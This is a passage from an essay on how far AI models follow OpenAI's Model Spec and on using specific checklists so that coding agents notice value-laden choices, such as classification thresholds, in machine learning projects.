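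There is little evidence on whether models follow these particular rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations covered 225 parts of the document, with fewer than three per part on average, so very few can have dealt with stating assumptions. None involved a model working as an agent. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, which may have raised its own score. The tests date from March 2026, before the new examples. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the October version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

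### Who notices the choice

An agent that overlooks the threshold won't ask about it, mention it, vary it or let someone else set it. Every remedy therefore needs either an agent that recognises value-laden choices or a checklist of such choices for it to follow.

A checklist is promising because the same choices recur in almost every machine learning project: the dataset, the label, the loss weighting, the threshold and the metric. Ordinary software could automate part of the checklist. The threshold of 0.5 doesn't appear in the filter's code, but software can find the line where it applies by searching for scikit-learn's standard prediction function, and can insert a warning there. Simson and colleagues mention research on notifications that alert developers to questionable decisions while they work.

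The items have to be specific. General hints did little in Nesta's tests or in Bui and colleagues' experiments, whereas a description of the setting was nearly always enough for the newer models in Zhang and Coston's experiments. "Consider the ethical implications" would probably do no better than those general hints, while "State the threshold and the ratio of error costs it implies" at least requires a calculation that somebody can check.

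A specific checklist contains only the choices its writers have already come across. One written for classifiers would include the filter's threshold, but not the question of whether small farms should count as much as large ones. Someone who knows farming cooperatives would have to add that.
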